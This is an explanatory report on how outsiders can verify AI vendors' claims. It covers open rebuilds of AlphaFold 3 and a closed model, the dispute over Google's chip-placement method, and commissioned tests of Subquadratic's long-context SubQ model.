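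SemIf trails Jev most in calibration, by ten points on JevBench, and this gap is also the easiest to reduce without a new design. Lin found Jev itself overconfident in search, where only 66% of the query-document pairs it scored above 0.9 in one test were relevant. Lin removed much of the error with a two-parameter correction fitted on 2,257 pairs from another year's test. Each version of Kev's weights is stored with a similar correction. Both models should get the same kind of correction on the same data before anyone attributes a calibration gap to architecture.

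Only TypeSafe could run the ablation needed to measure how much of the gap comes from the architecture, because the developers of the rebuilds don't know Jev's design or data.

### Checking the open projects

Publishing a project on GitHub or Hugging Face doesn't make its claims true. One entry in JevBench, openJev Verdict, advertised results for a model whose weights were missing from its Hugging Face page, so nobody could download them. Its configuration file was byte-for-byte identical to another project's, and Benchmark Heaven tested that project's weights instead. Leaving out the weights may have been an honest mistake, but until they appear, outsiders can't check openJev Verdict's results, just as they can't check TypeSafe's.

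A second entry, open-alternative-jev, worked but was very sensitive to the order of the options. In one set of questions, it had to judge whether an answer was acceptable. With "yes" as option A and "no" as option B, it was right 72% of the time. When Benchmark Heaven swapped the two, its accuracy fell to 21%.

The two scores add up to 93%. A model that chose the same letter for a question in both orders, whatever the letters stood for, would be right in exactly one of them, so its scores would add up to 100%. A model that answered every question correctly in both orders would reach 200%. In this test, open-alternative-jev's answers therefore seem to have depended very little on which letter meant "yes". Its average over both orders was 46.5%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

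A tester who had seen only the 72% might have taken it as evidence that a small open model could do much of Jev's work. Running every question in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes a simple preference for one letter, but takes about twice as much computation. Both Jev and the rebuilds should pass this check before anyone uses the rebuilds' scores in the argument from sufficiency.

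## What follows when a rebuild from a published description works or fails?

The developers who rebuilt Jev had to guess its design because TypeSafe hasn't described it. When a company publishes a description, outsiders can follow it and see whether they get the same results. Several groups rebuilt Google's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, and got similar accuracy. But a team that rebuilt Google's method for laying out computer chips found it worse than older methods, and the two sides still disagree about whether the method or the rebuild was at fault.

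### AlphaFold 3 and the missing code

Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024. The model takes a list of molecules, such as a protein and a possible drug, and predicts where their atoms will be when the molecules come together. One part of the network, the Pairformer, computes how the molecules' building blocks relate to each other. A diffusion module then starts from random atom positions and refines them step by step into a structure.

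The paper came without code or weights. It included pseudocode, which describes algorithms for human readers but can't be run. Researchers could use the model only through a website, for non-commercial work and with a restricted choice of molecules. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) quotes the journal's defence that it considers biosecurity in decisions about sharing code and works with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode.

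Many scientists objected. Undark notes that hundreds of academic groups had verified AlphaFold 2, while no third party had checked the new results. It also quotes a letter to *Nature* in which ten scientists called the disclosure "appropriate for an announcement on a company website". More than 1,000 people signed a protest letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*. The letter warned that turning the pseudocode into working code would take months.

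DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and did so that November (Callaway, 2024, *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*). Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, and only on request.

### What the rebuilds established

The startup Chai Discovery took about four months to build its model, Chai-1, which it released in September 2024, before DeepMind's code was public. Boltz-1 followed in November, and ByteDance's Protenix in January 2025. *Protenix-Mini+* (2025) describes all three as attempts to replicate AlphaFold 3's architecture and training method. Chai-1 is the cleanest test of the published description, although its developers added some new ideas. By the time Protenix came out, its developers could have consulted DeepMind's code.

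The description was detailed, but the Protenix team reported that it had to resolve ambiguous steps, correct typographical errors and make adjustments after seeing how the model behaved. Some rebuilders also changed the design on purpose. *PoseX* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting how drugs bind to proteins, lists two such changes in Boltz-1: a new diffusion process and a redesigned confidence model, which estimates how reliable a prediction is.

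*PoseX* calls Boltz-1's performance competitive. In the *Protenix-Mini+* tests, the three rebuilds' scores differed by about 1% on one measure (0.830 to 0.840) but by 15% on another (0.692 to 0.795). Protenix scored highest on four of the six measures and Boltz-1 on the other two.

Those scores compare the rebuilds with each other. ByteDance made a more direct comparison with the original in February 2026, when it released the 368-million-parameter Protenix-v1. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), ByteDance reports that the model outperforms AlphaFold 3 on a range of benchmarks with the same training data cutoff, model scale and computing budget per prediction. Without these conditions, a rebuild could score higher by learning from newer structures or making more attempts.

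AlphaFold 3's published description was enough for people outside DeepMind to build a model about as good, so its results can't have depended on anything only DeepMind had. But the rebuilders copied the training method along with the architecture, so their success doesn't show how much the architecture contributed.

A successful rebuild also doesn't show that every part of the design was necessary. Boltz-1 did well with a different diffusion process. Protenix-Mini, a smaller version of Protenix, uses 2 diffusion steps instead of 200. It lost almost nothing on one measure (0.828 against 0.830) but more on another (0.727 against 0.795). Anyone can run experiments like this on an open rebuild, which makes it easier to study what accounts for the model's performance.

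The rebuilds are still useful now that DeepMind's code is available. *Blitz* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up such models, describes plans to release weights based on Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1. It doesn't redistribute the AlphaFold 3 weights or anything derived from them, so users of the AlphaFold 3 version have to get DeepMind's permission first.

### Google's chip-layout method

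In June 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a method for arranging a chip's macros, which are large components such as memory. A good arrangement keeps the wires between components short and lets signals arrive on time. They claimed that their method produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts on all key measures. The main results came from five blocks of Google's AI chips (TPUs), whose designs are secret.

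The method, which Google later named AlphaChip, learns by trial and error:

1. It divides the chip into a grid and groups the small components into clusters.
2. A neural network places the macros on the grid one at a time.
3. A simpler program places the clusters, pulling connected parts together and pushing overlapping ones apart.
4. Another program calculates the cost of the layout.
5. The network receives the negative of this cost as its reward, adjusts its weights and tries again.

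The cost is a weighted sum:

cost = wire length + γ × density + λ × congestion

Google released code in January 2022. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a later defence of the method, calls the code fully open source. But the programs for steps 3 and 4 came only as binaries, which run on a computer but are hard for people to read. The release also lacked the TPU blocks and the code for simulated annealing, one of the older methods in the paper's comparison.

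*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) also found three different settings for γ and λ in the cost formula. The original paper set both to 0.01, the code used 1.0 for γ and 0.5 for λ, and Google engineers recommended 0.5 for both.

Suppose a layout scores 0.1 for wire length, 0.5 for density and 0.9 for congestion, which is close to Google's published example. With the engineers' settings, the cost is 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.8, and wire length makes up an eighth of it. With the paper's settings, the cost is 0.1 + 0.005 + 0.009 = 0.114, and wire length makes up almost nine tenths. A team that followed the paper would therefore have trained the network toward a different goal.

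### The first test and Google's reply

Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reverse-engineered the two binaries and prepared six test cases from three open chip designs. They compared Google's code with several alternatives, including human experts, a commercial program from Cadence and simulated annealing. Annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps every change that improves its score. Early on it also accepts some that worsen the score, so that it doesn't get stuck.

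Annealing produced shorter wires than Google's method in five of the six cases and a lower cost in four. Google's method did better in four cases on total negative slack, which measures how late signals arrive. Human experts outperformed Google's method on the two larger designs.

In their first response, reported by The Register (2023), Mirhoseini and Goldie said that the test didn't implement their method accurately. The network in the *Nature* paper had trained on 20 other chip blocks before it was evaluated on new ones, a step called pre-training, which the test left out. Goldie and colleagues later compared this to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by a version that had never seen a game of Go. In their own work on Ariane, an open processor design, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the quality that a pre-trained one reached in six.

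They also objected that the test used too little computing power, stopped training too early and relied on chip technology that was many years old. Some of these differences are easy to see in the settings, which also include those of a second test that the San Diego team ran later:

| | Google's paper | 2023 test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's pre-trained weights |
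| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Chip technology | 7 nm or smaller | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The San Diego team had a good defense for not pre-training. According to Google's instructions, training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in the paper, and Google hadn't released the pre-trained weights. Goldie and colleagues reply that the code always supported pre-training, which only means running the method on several examples, but outsiders didn't have Google's examples.

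Both sides therefore had a point. The test followed the public instructions, so it was a fair test of what Google had released, but it was a weak test of Google's claims because it didn't run the full method from the paper.

The critics' work was also hard to reproduce. Goldie and colleagues write that they asked more than ten times for the files behind the results on 45 nm designs and didn't get them. The 12 nm designs were proprietary.

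### The second test

In August 2024, Google released weights pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. The San Diego team then used them to repeat the comparison in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. The team ran almost ten times as many programs to collect experience and trained for up to twice the suggested number of rounds. They kept eight GPUs because Google researchers had recommended that setup in a 2022 paper.

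The team first checked that it was running the method correctly. Google had published a cost of 0.787 for its version of Ariane. The team got 0.772 when training from scratch and 0.761 with the pre-trained weights, both slightly better than Google's figure. This makes it much harder to blame the later results on a faulty setup.

Their results for BlackParrot, an open four-core processor, show both what Google's objection got right and where it fell short. The figures are the total length of wire in metres:

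| Method | 2023 test, 45 nm | Second test, 45 nm | Second test, 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's method, from scratch | 36.8 | 47.8 | 11.4 |
| Google's method, pre-trained | | 33.2 | 8.9 |
| Simulated annealing | 30.9 | 28.9 | 7.3 |
| Human experts | 25.9 | 25.9 | 6.5 |
| Commercial program | 23.1 | 23.1 | 6.1 |

Pre-training shortened the wires by 31% on the 45 nm version and 22% on the 7 nm version, so leaving it out of the first test could have mattered a lot. But the pre-trained network still came last among the four approaches, and on the 45 nm version it used about 24 times as much computation as annealing.

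BlackParrot is one of the worse designs for Google's method. Across the nine test cases, annealing produced shorter wires than the pre-trained network in seven and a lower cost-function value in six. Google's method again did better on total negative slack in six of the nine. The commercial program had the shortest wires in eight.

The results support only part of Google's account of pre-training. On Ariane, a network trained from scratch found a good layout about as quickly as a pre-trained one. But on a design four times as large, only the pre-trained networks found a usable layout.

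Some differences from the *Nature* paper remain. Cheng and colleagues used half as many programs to collect experience, though they cite Google's own research to argue that more would only have made training faster. They also left out a newer program for placing the clusters, which Goldie and colleagues recommend, because they were testing the original claims. Google's current internal version could be better than the one they tested.

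### Where the dispute stands

The engineer Igor Markov made the broadest case against the *Nature* paper. In *The False Dawn* (2023), he argued that the paper withheld most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results, and he expanded the argument a year later in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. For example, the paper's claimed six hours didn't include pre-training time.

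Markov's analysis relied on the first San Diego test and on an unpublished study by a second Google team. That team, which had access to TPU blocks and Google's internal code, also found that annealing did better. Goldie and colleagues respond that an internal committee judged the study's conclusions unsupported by its experiments. They also point out that Markov didn't disclose being one of the study's authors or having a job at Synopsys, which sells competing software. The ACM, which published the longer article, has since attached an expression of concern to it while investigating its content and disclosures.

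Markov also questioned the integrity of Google's paper. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. *Nature* investigated the paper and added an addendum in September 2024 instead of retracting it. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor's conclusion that there was "little that actually needs correcting".

The best evidence in "That Chip Has Sailed" is that Google uses AlphaChip for its own chips. The paper lists 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, and argues that Google wouldn't risk a multibillion-dollar chip project to defend a research paper. This is a reasonable argument that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but it doesn't show that simulated annealing or a commercial layout program would have done worse on the same blocks.

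Google did run such a comparison, a blind study of 20 TPU blocks in 2020. Google's method beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. But outsiders can't check the result, because they don't have the blocks and the vendors' licences prohibit publishing comparisons.

Results on shared public designs would help. The chip researcher Patrick Madden told Communications of the ACM that "Everybody has a secret sauce", which is why the field has open benchmarks that let companies compare layouts while keeping their methods private. The magazine later asked Google for benchmark results and didn't get them. Goldie and colleagues say they have published results on Ariane and on designs from a 2015 contest, though Markov objects that the contest designs contain only a handful of macros.

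Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful published reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025. A Google team had replicated the results before the code release, but it had access to material that outsiders lack. The published method probably doesn't generally beat good existing methods on public designs. It is still unknown whether it beat them on Google's five TPU blocks in 2021. Researchers continue to develop the idea. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip with being the first to treat macro placement as a reinforcement learning problem, but criticizes how much experience it needs to learn.

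### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

A rebuild can fail because the original claim is false, because the description leaves something out, or because the rebuilders made a mistake. It is much less likely to succeed by accident. A success is therefore strong evidence for the claim even when the description is incomplete, but how strongly a failure counts against the claim depends on how complete the description is.

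Suppose someone thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true. With a full description, a competent team would succeed 80% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false, perhaps because of a flawed test. With a partial description, the figures are 20% and 2%. After one attempt, this person should consider the claim true with these probabilities:

| | After a success | After a failure |
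|---|---|---|
| Full description | 94% | 17% |
| Partial description | 91% | 45% |

The last figure is 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.98). The numbers are invented, but when a description leaves out a detail that makes a rebuild unlikely to succeed even if the claim is true, a failure barely lowers the probability that the claim is true.

If ten teams fail to rebuild a model and all lack the same training data, their failures may have the same cause and shouldn't count as ten separate pieces of evidence. The second chip test was more informative than the first mainly because Google had supplied the missing weights.

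If the published description is partial, rebuilders fill the gaps with their own ideas. As with the rebuilds of Jev, matching the vendor's performance then wouldn't show that the vendor's design produces it.

### What a description must contain

For a failure to count against a claim, the description has to cover at least six things. The chip dispute shows what happens when they are missing or unclear:

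| Item | What rebuilders need | Problem in the chip dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Every operation, including how to prepare the inputs | The paper didn't mention that the clustering step used initial positions from commercial software |
| Sizes and settings | The dimensions of the network and every weight in its objective | The paper, the code and Google's engineers gave different cost weights |
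| Data | The training examples, or a way to assemble equivalent ones | The 20 practice blocks were secret |
| Training schedule | The order and length of each stage, and when to stop | Google's instructions suggested 200 rounds, but its researchers later objected that training hadn't converged |
| Compute | The type and number of machines | The paper used 16 GPUs, while a later Google paper recommended 8 |
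| Evaluation code | The test cases, the scoring program and the competing methods | The TPU blocks and the annealing code were secret |

It can be hard to tell in advance which omissions matter. In the first chip test, using the initial positions shortened the wires by 7 to 10%, so the missing step looked important. In the second, leaving them out made no clear difference, and Goldie and colleagues also found no loss of quality without them.

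AlphaFold 3's description did better on this list. It gave the algorithms in pseudocode, and later developers knew enough about the model's size and training data to match them. Rebuilders could also compare their predictions with those from DeepMind's website, at least for the molecules it accepted.

Rebuilders should first reproduce a result that the developer has published, as the San Diego team did with Ariane. They should also repeat their runs. In the second chip test, two runs with identical settings and the same random seed sometimes ended differently, with one learning and the other failing. Rebuilders should also publish their own files so that the developer can look for mistakes.

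A vendor that publishes only a partial description looks open, gets the credit if a rebuild works, and can blame any failure on the parts it withheld. It would be fairer for the vendor to state in advance which test it would accept as evidence against its claim. Without a published design for Jev, even the failure of every rebuild would have been almost no evidence of whether its architecture works as claimed.

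## What did paid third-party tests establish about SubQ?

A vendor can keep its design secret and still pay an outside company to test the model, as Subquadratic did with SubQ. The startup launched SubQ on May 5, 2026, with $29 million in seed funding and a claimed input limit of 12 million tokens, according to SiliconANGLE's *Subquadratic launches with $29M to bring 12M-token context windows to AI* (2026). The company said SubQ needed almost 1,000 times less computation for attention at that length than other leading models. *Miami startup Subquadratic claims 1,000x AI efficiency gain with SubQ model* reports that researchers demanded independent proof.

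Over the next six weeks, Subquadratic explained the general idea in *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026), and on May 11 Appen, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, summarized its first tests of the model. A second Appen summary and a technical report followed on June 16. According to the second summary, Subquadratic had engaged Appen.

### Reading 6,000 tokens instead of six million

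In sparse attention, each token uses information from only some of the earlier tokens. Some models select these by position, for example the last 4,000 tokens, which takes little compute but leaves out anything further back. Subquadratic calls its method Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA) and says it selects by content, so a clause on page 900 of a contract could still use a definition on page 2.

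In an input of 12 million tokens, the average token has six million earlier ones. If attention does 1,000 times less work, each token can read only 6,000 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 2 ÷ 1,000 = 6,000

This assumes that selecting the 6,000 costs nothing.

The technical report, *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* by Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, puts the share of token pairs that SSA reads at 12 million tokens at 0.13%. That is a saving of about 770 times, somewhat less than "nearly 1,000". If the count includes only earlier tokens, the savings at shorter lengths imply almost the same number of tokens read:

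| Input length | Average number of earlier tokens | Reported saving | Implied tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128K | 65,536 | 8.0× | 8,192 |
| 512K | 262,144 | 31.5× | 8,322 |
| 1M | 524,288 | 64.5× | 8,128 |
| 12M | 6,000,000 | about 770× | 7,800 |

Each token therefore seems to attend to about 8,000 others, however long the input is, so the compute needed for attention would grow linearly with input length. A fixed limit would also explain why Ramirez and colleagues found SSA no faster than standard attention at about 16,000 tokens. At that length, the average token has only about 8,000 earlier ones, so there is little to skip.

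### The cost of choosing

Choosing the right 8,000 tokens can cost more than reading them. The Chinese lab DeepSeek has published a sparse attention method that works in two steps:

1. A small component called the lightning indexer gives every earlier token a relevance score.
2. The main attention reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

The second step's computation grows linearly with input length, but the first step still compares every pair of tokens, so its computation grows with the square of the length, even though each comparison takes little. Ramirez and colleagues calculate that the indexer needs as many operations as the main attention at about 52,000 tokens, 16 times as many at one million and 190 times as many at 12 million. These counts come from a competitor and deserve some caution. DeepSeek also designed the indexer to run at low numerical precision, which makes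 each operation faster but doesn't change the quadratic growth.

Even very cheap scoring would ruin a 1,000-fold saving at 12 million tokens:

| Cost of scoring a token, relative to reading it | Total cost per token, in tokens read | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 6,000 | 1,000× |
| 0.1% | 12,000 | 500× |
| 1% | 66,000 | 91× |
| 5% | 306,000 | 20× |

A roughly 1,000-fold saving is therefore only possible if the model avoids scoring every earlier token. Ramirez and colleagues write that SSA's selection is linear too, but they treat the mechanism as outside the scope of their report. Their comparison with DeepSeek seems to leave out the operations SSA needs for selection. At one million tokens, they count 568.3 trillion operations per layer for their own method, the same number as for DeepSeek's second step alone. The two counts also match at every other length, while DeepSeek's total includes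 the indexer.

A model can select which tokens to read without scoring every one. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Millidge, 2026) describes a method from the AI company Zyphra that builds a tree of summaries. Suppose a model divides 12 million tokens into 12,000 blocks of 1,000, and the blocks into 120 groups of 100. For each token, the model could score the 120 groups, then score the 1,000 blocks in the best ten groups and read the best six blocks. Choosing those blocks takes 1,120 scores instead of millions, but the model can miss an important token if a summary is poor.

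Millidge added the method to existing models with a short training run of a billion tokens and reports that the models kept their performance on retrieval, mathematics and coding. The method's total computation still grows slightly faster than linearly, while Subquadratic makes the stronger claim that its selection is fully linear. Millidge's result makes that claim more believable, though SSA may work quite differently.

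### 56 times faster, for one layer

Appen's best evidence concerns speed. For *Benchmarking Subquadratic's latest model & SSA Kernel* (Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh, 2026), Appen reviewed the key code of SSA and ran it next to FlashAttention-2, a widely used program for standard attention, on Nvidia's B200 chip. It averaged five timed runs at each of four lengths. Subquadratic's own post gives the individual times, and Appen's summary the operation counts:

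| Input length | FlashAttention-2 | SSA | Speed-up | Reduction in operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128K | 0.320 s | 0.047 s | 6.9× | 7.9× |
| 256K | 1.27 s | 0.094 s | 13.5× | 15.7× |
| 512K | 5.23 s | 0.190 s | 27.5× | 31.5× |
| 1M | 21.4 s | 0.381 s | 56.2× | 62.8× |

When the input was eight times longer, SSA took about eight times as long and FlashAttention-2 took 67 times as long. These timings are much better evidence of linear scaling than timing an API, because Appen knew the hardware and had seen the code. If the timed code included selection, as Appen's description suggests, selection was also close to linear up to one million tokens.

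SSA's time grew 8.19-fold, slightly more than eightfold, which allows a rough estimate for longer inputs. If all of the excess came from a part of the computation that grows quadratically, that part would take less than 3% of the time at one million tokens and would add about a third to the linear part at 12 million. SSA would still be far faster than standard attention at that length. But Appen's published timings stop at one million tokens, and a computation that no longer fits on one chip can slow down for other reasons.

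The factor of 56 depends on the baseline, FlashAttention-2. At one million tokens, FlashAttention-2 performed 9,095 trillion operations in 21.4 seconds, or about 425 trillion per second, which is only 19% of the B200's peak of roughly 2,250 trillion. *FlashAttention-4*, a paper from March 2026, presents a program that reaches 71% of the peak on the same kind of chip. At that rate, standard attention would take about 5.7 seconds, and SSA would be 15 times faster instead of 56. Subquadratic says it used FlashAttention-2 because FlashAttention-3 was no faster on the B200, but it doesn't discuss FlashAttention-4. SSA reached only about 17% of the peak, so its developers could probably speed it up as well.

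The test also covered only attention. Appen calls the times "end-to-end", but its operation count is what a single attention layer with a hidden dimension of 4,096 would need, and Subquadratic later described the 56-fold speed-up as applying to one attention layer. A model must also process each token through its weights, which SSA doesn't make cheaper. For a textbook layer of that width, with free selection of 8,192 tokens, the savings would be:

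| Input length | Attention's comparisons alone | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|
| 128K | 8× | 2.7× |
| 1M | 64× | 17× |
| 12M | 768× | 193× |

A customer would therefore see a much smaller gain than the headline figure, especially with inputs of ordinary length, though the gain would still be large at a million tokens.

### Can it find a planted fact?

Appen tested whether SubQ's fast selector picks the right tokens, using the API without access to the weights. Its May tests included RULER, a set of 13 tasks from Nvidia, with inputs of 128,000 tokens. SubQ scored 95.6% overall and found a single planted fact every time. When the text also contained similar decoys, its score fell from 96% to 83% to 68% across three increasingly difficult versions. Appen calls this pattern normal for all architectures, but gives no results for a standard model on the same questions.

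SSA reads about an eighth of all token pairs at 128,000 tokens, but only about one in 770 at 12 million. A good score at the shorter length is therefore weak evidence that selection still works when it has to be almost a hundred times stricter.

Appen also ran MRCR, which hides eight similar items in a long text, on inputs of half a million to a million tokens. SubQ scored 86.2% on 100 samples. At the launch, however, Dangel had given scores of 83 for a research model and 65.9 for the production model, the latter also verified by a third party. Subquadratic lists 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 74.0% for GPT-5.5, which are both below Appen's score for SubQ but above the production model's 65.9%. The 20-point gap between SubQ's 86.2% and 65.9% is too large to be chance if both tests used about 100 samples. Appen describes the model it tested only as the "latest model release".

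In June, Subquadratic itself cast doubt on this benchmark. Ramirez and colleagues write that the versions with the best MRCR scores were not consistently the best at analysing code and contracts, and often felt worse to use. Raising the score sometimes made the model worse at those tasks. Even if Appen measured the score correctly, the score would be a poor guide to what customers would get.

In June, Appen ran the first outside test of the 12-million-token claim. At each text length, it hid one fact in each of 50 texts. *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval & LiveCodeBench* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) reports that the model returned all 50 facts at one and two million tokens, and 49 of 50 at six and 12 million. With 50 samples, a score of 98% is compatible with a true rate from about 89% to almost 100%.

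Appen tested a "nano variant" of the model on the two longest inputs. Ramirez and colleagues attribute the same 98% to SubQ 1.1 Small, without mentioning a variant. They also say the 12-million-token dataset "was prepared for third-party verification", which suggests that Subquadratic supplied the questions.

The test shows that some version of the model could accept 12 million tokens and find something in them. But it is about the easiest possible test of selection, because a random identifier in unrelated prose looks different from everything around it, and an ordinary search program could find it. Mai and Attia (2025) warn that a model can accept long inputs without handling them well, so they chose harder tasks for *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford leaderboard.

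### Reasoning over long inputs

Neither of Appen's summaries reports a test of reasoning over millions of tokens. In May, SubQ fixed 81.8% of the software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, and in June it solved 89.7% of 1,055 programming problems in LiveCodeBench with four attempts at each. These are good scores, but neither benchmark requires a model to read a million tokens at once. LiveCodeBench's programming-contest problems are short, and the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified can be fixed without reading that much, although they come from large code repositories.

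Sparse attention might have trouble with questions that depend on everything in the input. To find the most common word in a book, for example, a model has to take every page into account. Ramirez and colleagues found that most of SubQ 1.1 Small's remaining errors on RULER came from such tasks. The model still scored 99.12% overall, so the problem was small at 128,000 tokens, but those results don't show how large it is at 12 million.

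A contract review would combine both difficulties, because the model would have to find several clauses that look unremarkable on their own and work out how they affect each other. Ramirez and colleagues tracked tasks like this during development, using their own staff as graders, but decided not to report the scores because the tests weren't standardized.

### An existing model with new attention

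According to the June report, Ramirez and colleagues built SubQ from "an existing open-weight frontier model" by replacing its standard attention with SSA. They then extended its input limit in stages from 262,000 to two million tokens. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) adds that the training used about a trillion tokens of books, documents and code.

The company hasn't named the original model in either document. Several open models accept about 262,000 tokens, including some of Alibaba's Qwen models, so the limit alone isn't enough to identify the original. It is also unclear whether the version Appen tested in May started from the same model.

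Adapting an open model is a sensible way for a startup to save money, and it doesn't make SSA any less new. But much of SubQ's knowledge presumably came from the original model, so the coding and science tests mainly measure how much of that knowledge it kept through the conversion. The obvious control is to run the original model on the same questions, but an outsider can't do that without knowing which model it was.

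The report is also more cautious than the launch was about crediting SSA for the results. In more than 100 experiments, training on long texts was the most consistent predictor of better retrieval. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that they never gave the same training to models with other architectures, which might have improved just as much. They argue that SSA made the training affordable, which would be a real contribution even if another architecture could learn the same skill at a higher cost.

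### What Subquadratic has released since June

In June, only selected partners could use SubQ 1.1 Small, and Subquadratic planned to release models later in the year with limits of two to 12 million tokens. Its first widely available products were smaller in scope. According to its home page, the company introduced SubQ Snap in October. Snap is a decision model like Jev and accepts up to 384,000 tokens. It costs $0.04 per million tokens, almost the same as Jev.

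On December 2, the company released SubQ Savant, a general language model with a limit of four million tokens. In *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model...*, Alex Whedon, by then chief executive, told Dotson (2026) that customers needed time to get used to such long inputs before the limit rose to 12 million. That may be true, since he also said most customers used no more than 100,000 or 200,000 tokens. But the lower limit could also have a technical reason, as the June report mentions problems with numerical precision above about eight million tokens.

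Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) contains the company's most relevant results so far. Savant scored 92.6% on all 13 RULER tasks at four million tokens, a much harder test than finding one fact. It also scored 68% on LongBench V2, which tests understanding of texts of up to two million tokens. These are the company's own figures, and it gives no competitor's score for either test.

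Savant scored slightly higher than four competitors on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning across several documents (84.5%, against 84.2% for GPT-6 Luna). But Artificial Analysis (2025) designed the test for inputs of about 100,000 tokens, so the result is no evidence that Savant reasons well over millions of tokens.

The announcement also says Savant always uses the same amount of computation per token. The company's measurements come close to that. Savant took 10.28 seconds to begin answering at one million tokens and 45.00 seconds at four million, so four times the input took 4.4 times as long.

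Its operation counts, which include selection this time, fit less well. They show a saving per attention layer of 23 times at 128,000 tokens and 575 times at four million. If SSA's cost per token stayed constant, the second figure would be at least 700. Either the cost per token rises by about a quarter over that range, or the two figures measure slightly different things. Total cost still grows much more slowly than quadratically.

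Savant is now on general sale, so outsiders can run their own long-input tests and time the responses. Subquadratic still controls the hardware and keeps the algorithm proprietary.

### Magic's 100 million tokens

The coding startup Magic claimed a 1,000-fold saving in compute on very long inputs before Subquadratic did. In August 2024, it announced LTM-2-mini, a model with a limit of 100 million tokens, or about ten million lines of code. Magic said that at that length, its method needed roughly one-thousandth as much compute for each token of output as the attention in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It announced about $320 million in new funding at the same time.

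Magic published no technical paper, weights or outside tests of LTM-2-mini. It did release HashHop, the test it had used, in which a model follows a chain of random strings scattered through a long input, each leading to the next. Since the strings are random, the model can't guess the next one or rely on a summary. This is a better test than asking it to find a single planted fact, but only Magic could run it on LTM-2-mini.

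Magic doesn't seem to have ever released the model to the public. In May 2026, its blog appeared to have been inactive since 2024, though its website still advertised jobs. The model may have worked as described but been too weak at everything else to sell, or the company may have changed its plans. Outsiders have no measurements that could distinguish these explanations from a false claim.

SubQ is already in a better position because Appen saw code whose computation grew almost linearly with input length, and customers can now buy a model that accepts four million tokens. Both facts would still count in SubQ's favour if Subquadratic shut down.

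### The terms of a commissioned test

Appen has a reputation to protect, which makes its numbers more credible than Subquadratic's own, but it also has an incentive to keep Subquadratic as a client. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh state that Appen worked with full independence, and the full report includes a signed attestation. Even so, an honest tester's results can mislead if the client decides what to test and which results to publish.

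Suppose a vendor has five versions of a model that would each answer 80% of a very large set of questions correctly. It pays to have each version tested on 100 questions. The scores will vary by about four points through luck alone, and the best of the five will average almost 85%. If the vendor publishes only that one, readers will see a score that is almost five points too high, even though the tester measured everything correctly.

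The contract therefore matters as much as the measurements. For SubQ, the public summaries answer some of the relevant questions and leave others open:

| Question | Answer for SubQ |
|---|---|
| Which version did the tester use, and can customers buy it? | Appen used a "nano variant" at 12 million tokens. Savant, the model on general sale, came later. |
| Does the product run the code that the tester reviewed? | Appen reviewed the attention code but tested the model through an API. The May summary includes no check that connects the two. |
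| Who chose the tests, the lengths and the baseline? | Open |
| Who wrote the questions? | Most came from public benchmarks. Subquadratic seems to have prepared the set for 12 million tokens. |
| Can the tester publish bad results without the vendor's consent? | Open |
| Can someone else repeat the test? | The benchmarks are public, but the attention code isn't. |

The second question matters most for a claim about architecture. Appen could have reviewed a linear attention program while the API ran a different model. There is no sign that this happened, but Appen could rule it out only by starting the service itself from the reviewed code or by auditing the service under a confidentiality agreement.

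Subquadratic has also agreed to terms, announced in May, that would address some of the other questions. The evaluation company LayerLens would publish SubQ's results on individual test questions, comparisons with other models and a report on SubQ's limitations. It would also repeat the tests for later versions, which would make it much harder to publish only the best score.

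## What can an independent benchmark settle?

Subquadratic hired Appen to test SubQ, and most of the terms are unknown. Independent benchmarks avoid this problem because they are designed and run by people with no stake in the vendor. But those people still access a closed product the way any customer does, by sending requests to an endpoint (the service's web address) and collecting the responses.

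### What an endpoint includes

A benchmark of a closed product measures how its endpoint behaved on the day of the test. That depends on the model, but also on what the vendor has built around it:

| Part of the service | How it can change a score |
|---|---|
| Hidden prompt | The vendor adds instructions to every request, which can improve answers or cause refusals |
| Tools | A search engine or calculator supplies answers that the model couldn't produce alone |
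| Routing | The service passes some requests to a different model |
| Caching | The service returns a stored answer to a question it has seen before |
| Updates | The vendor replaces the model but keeps its name |

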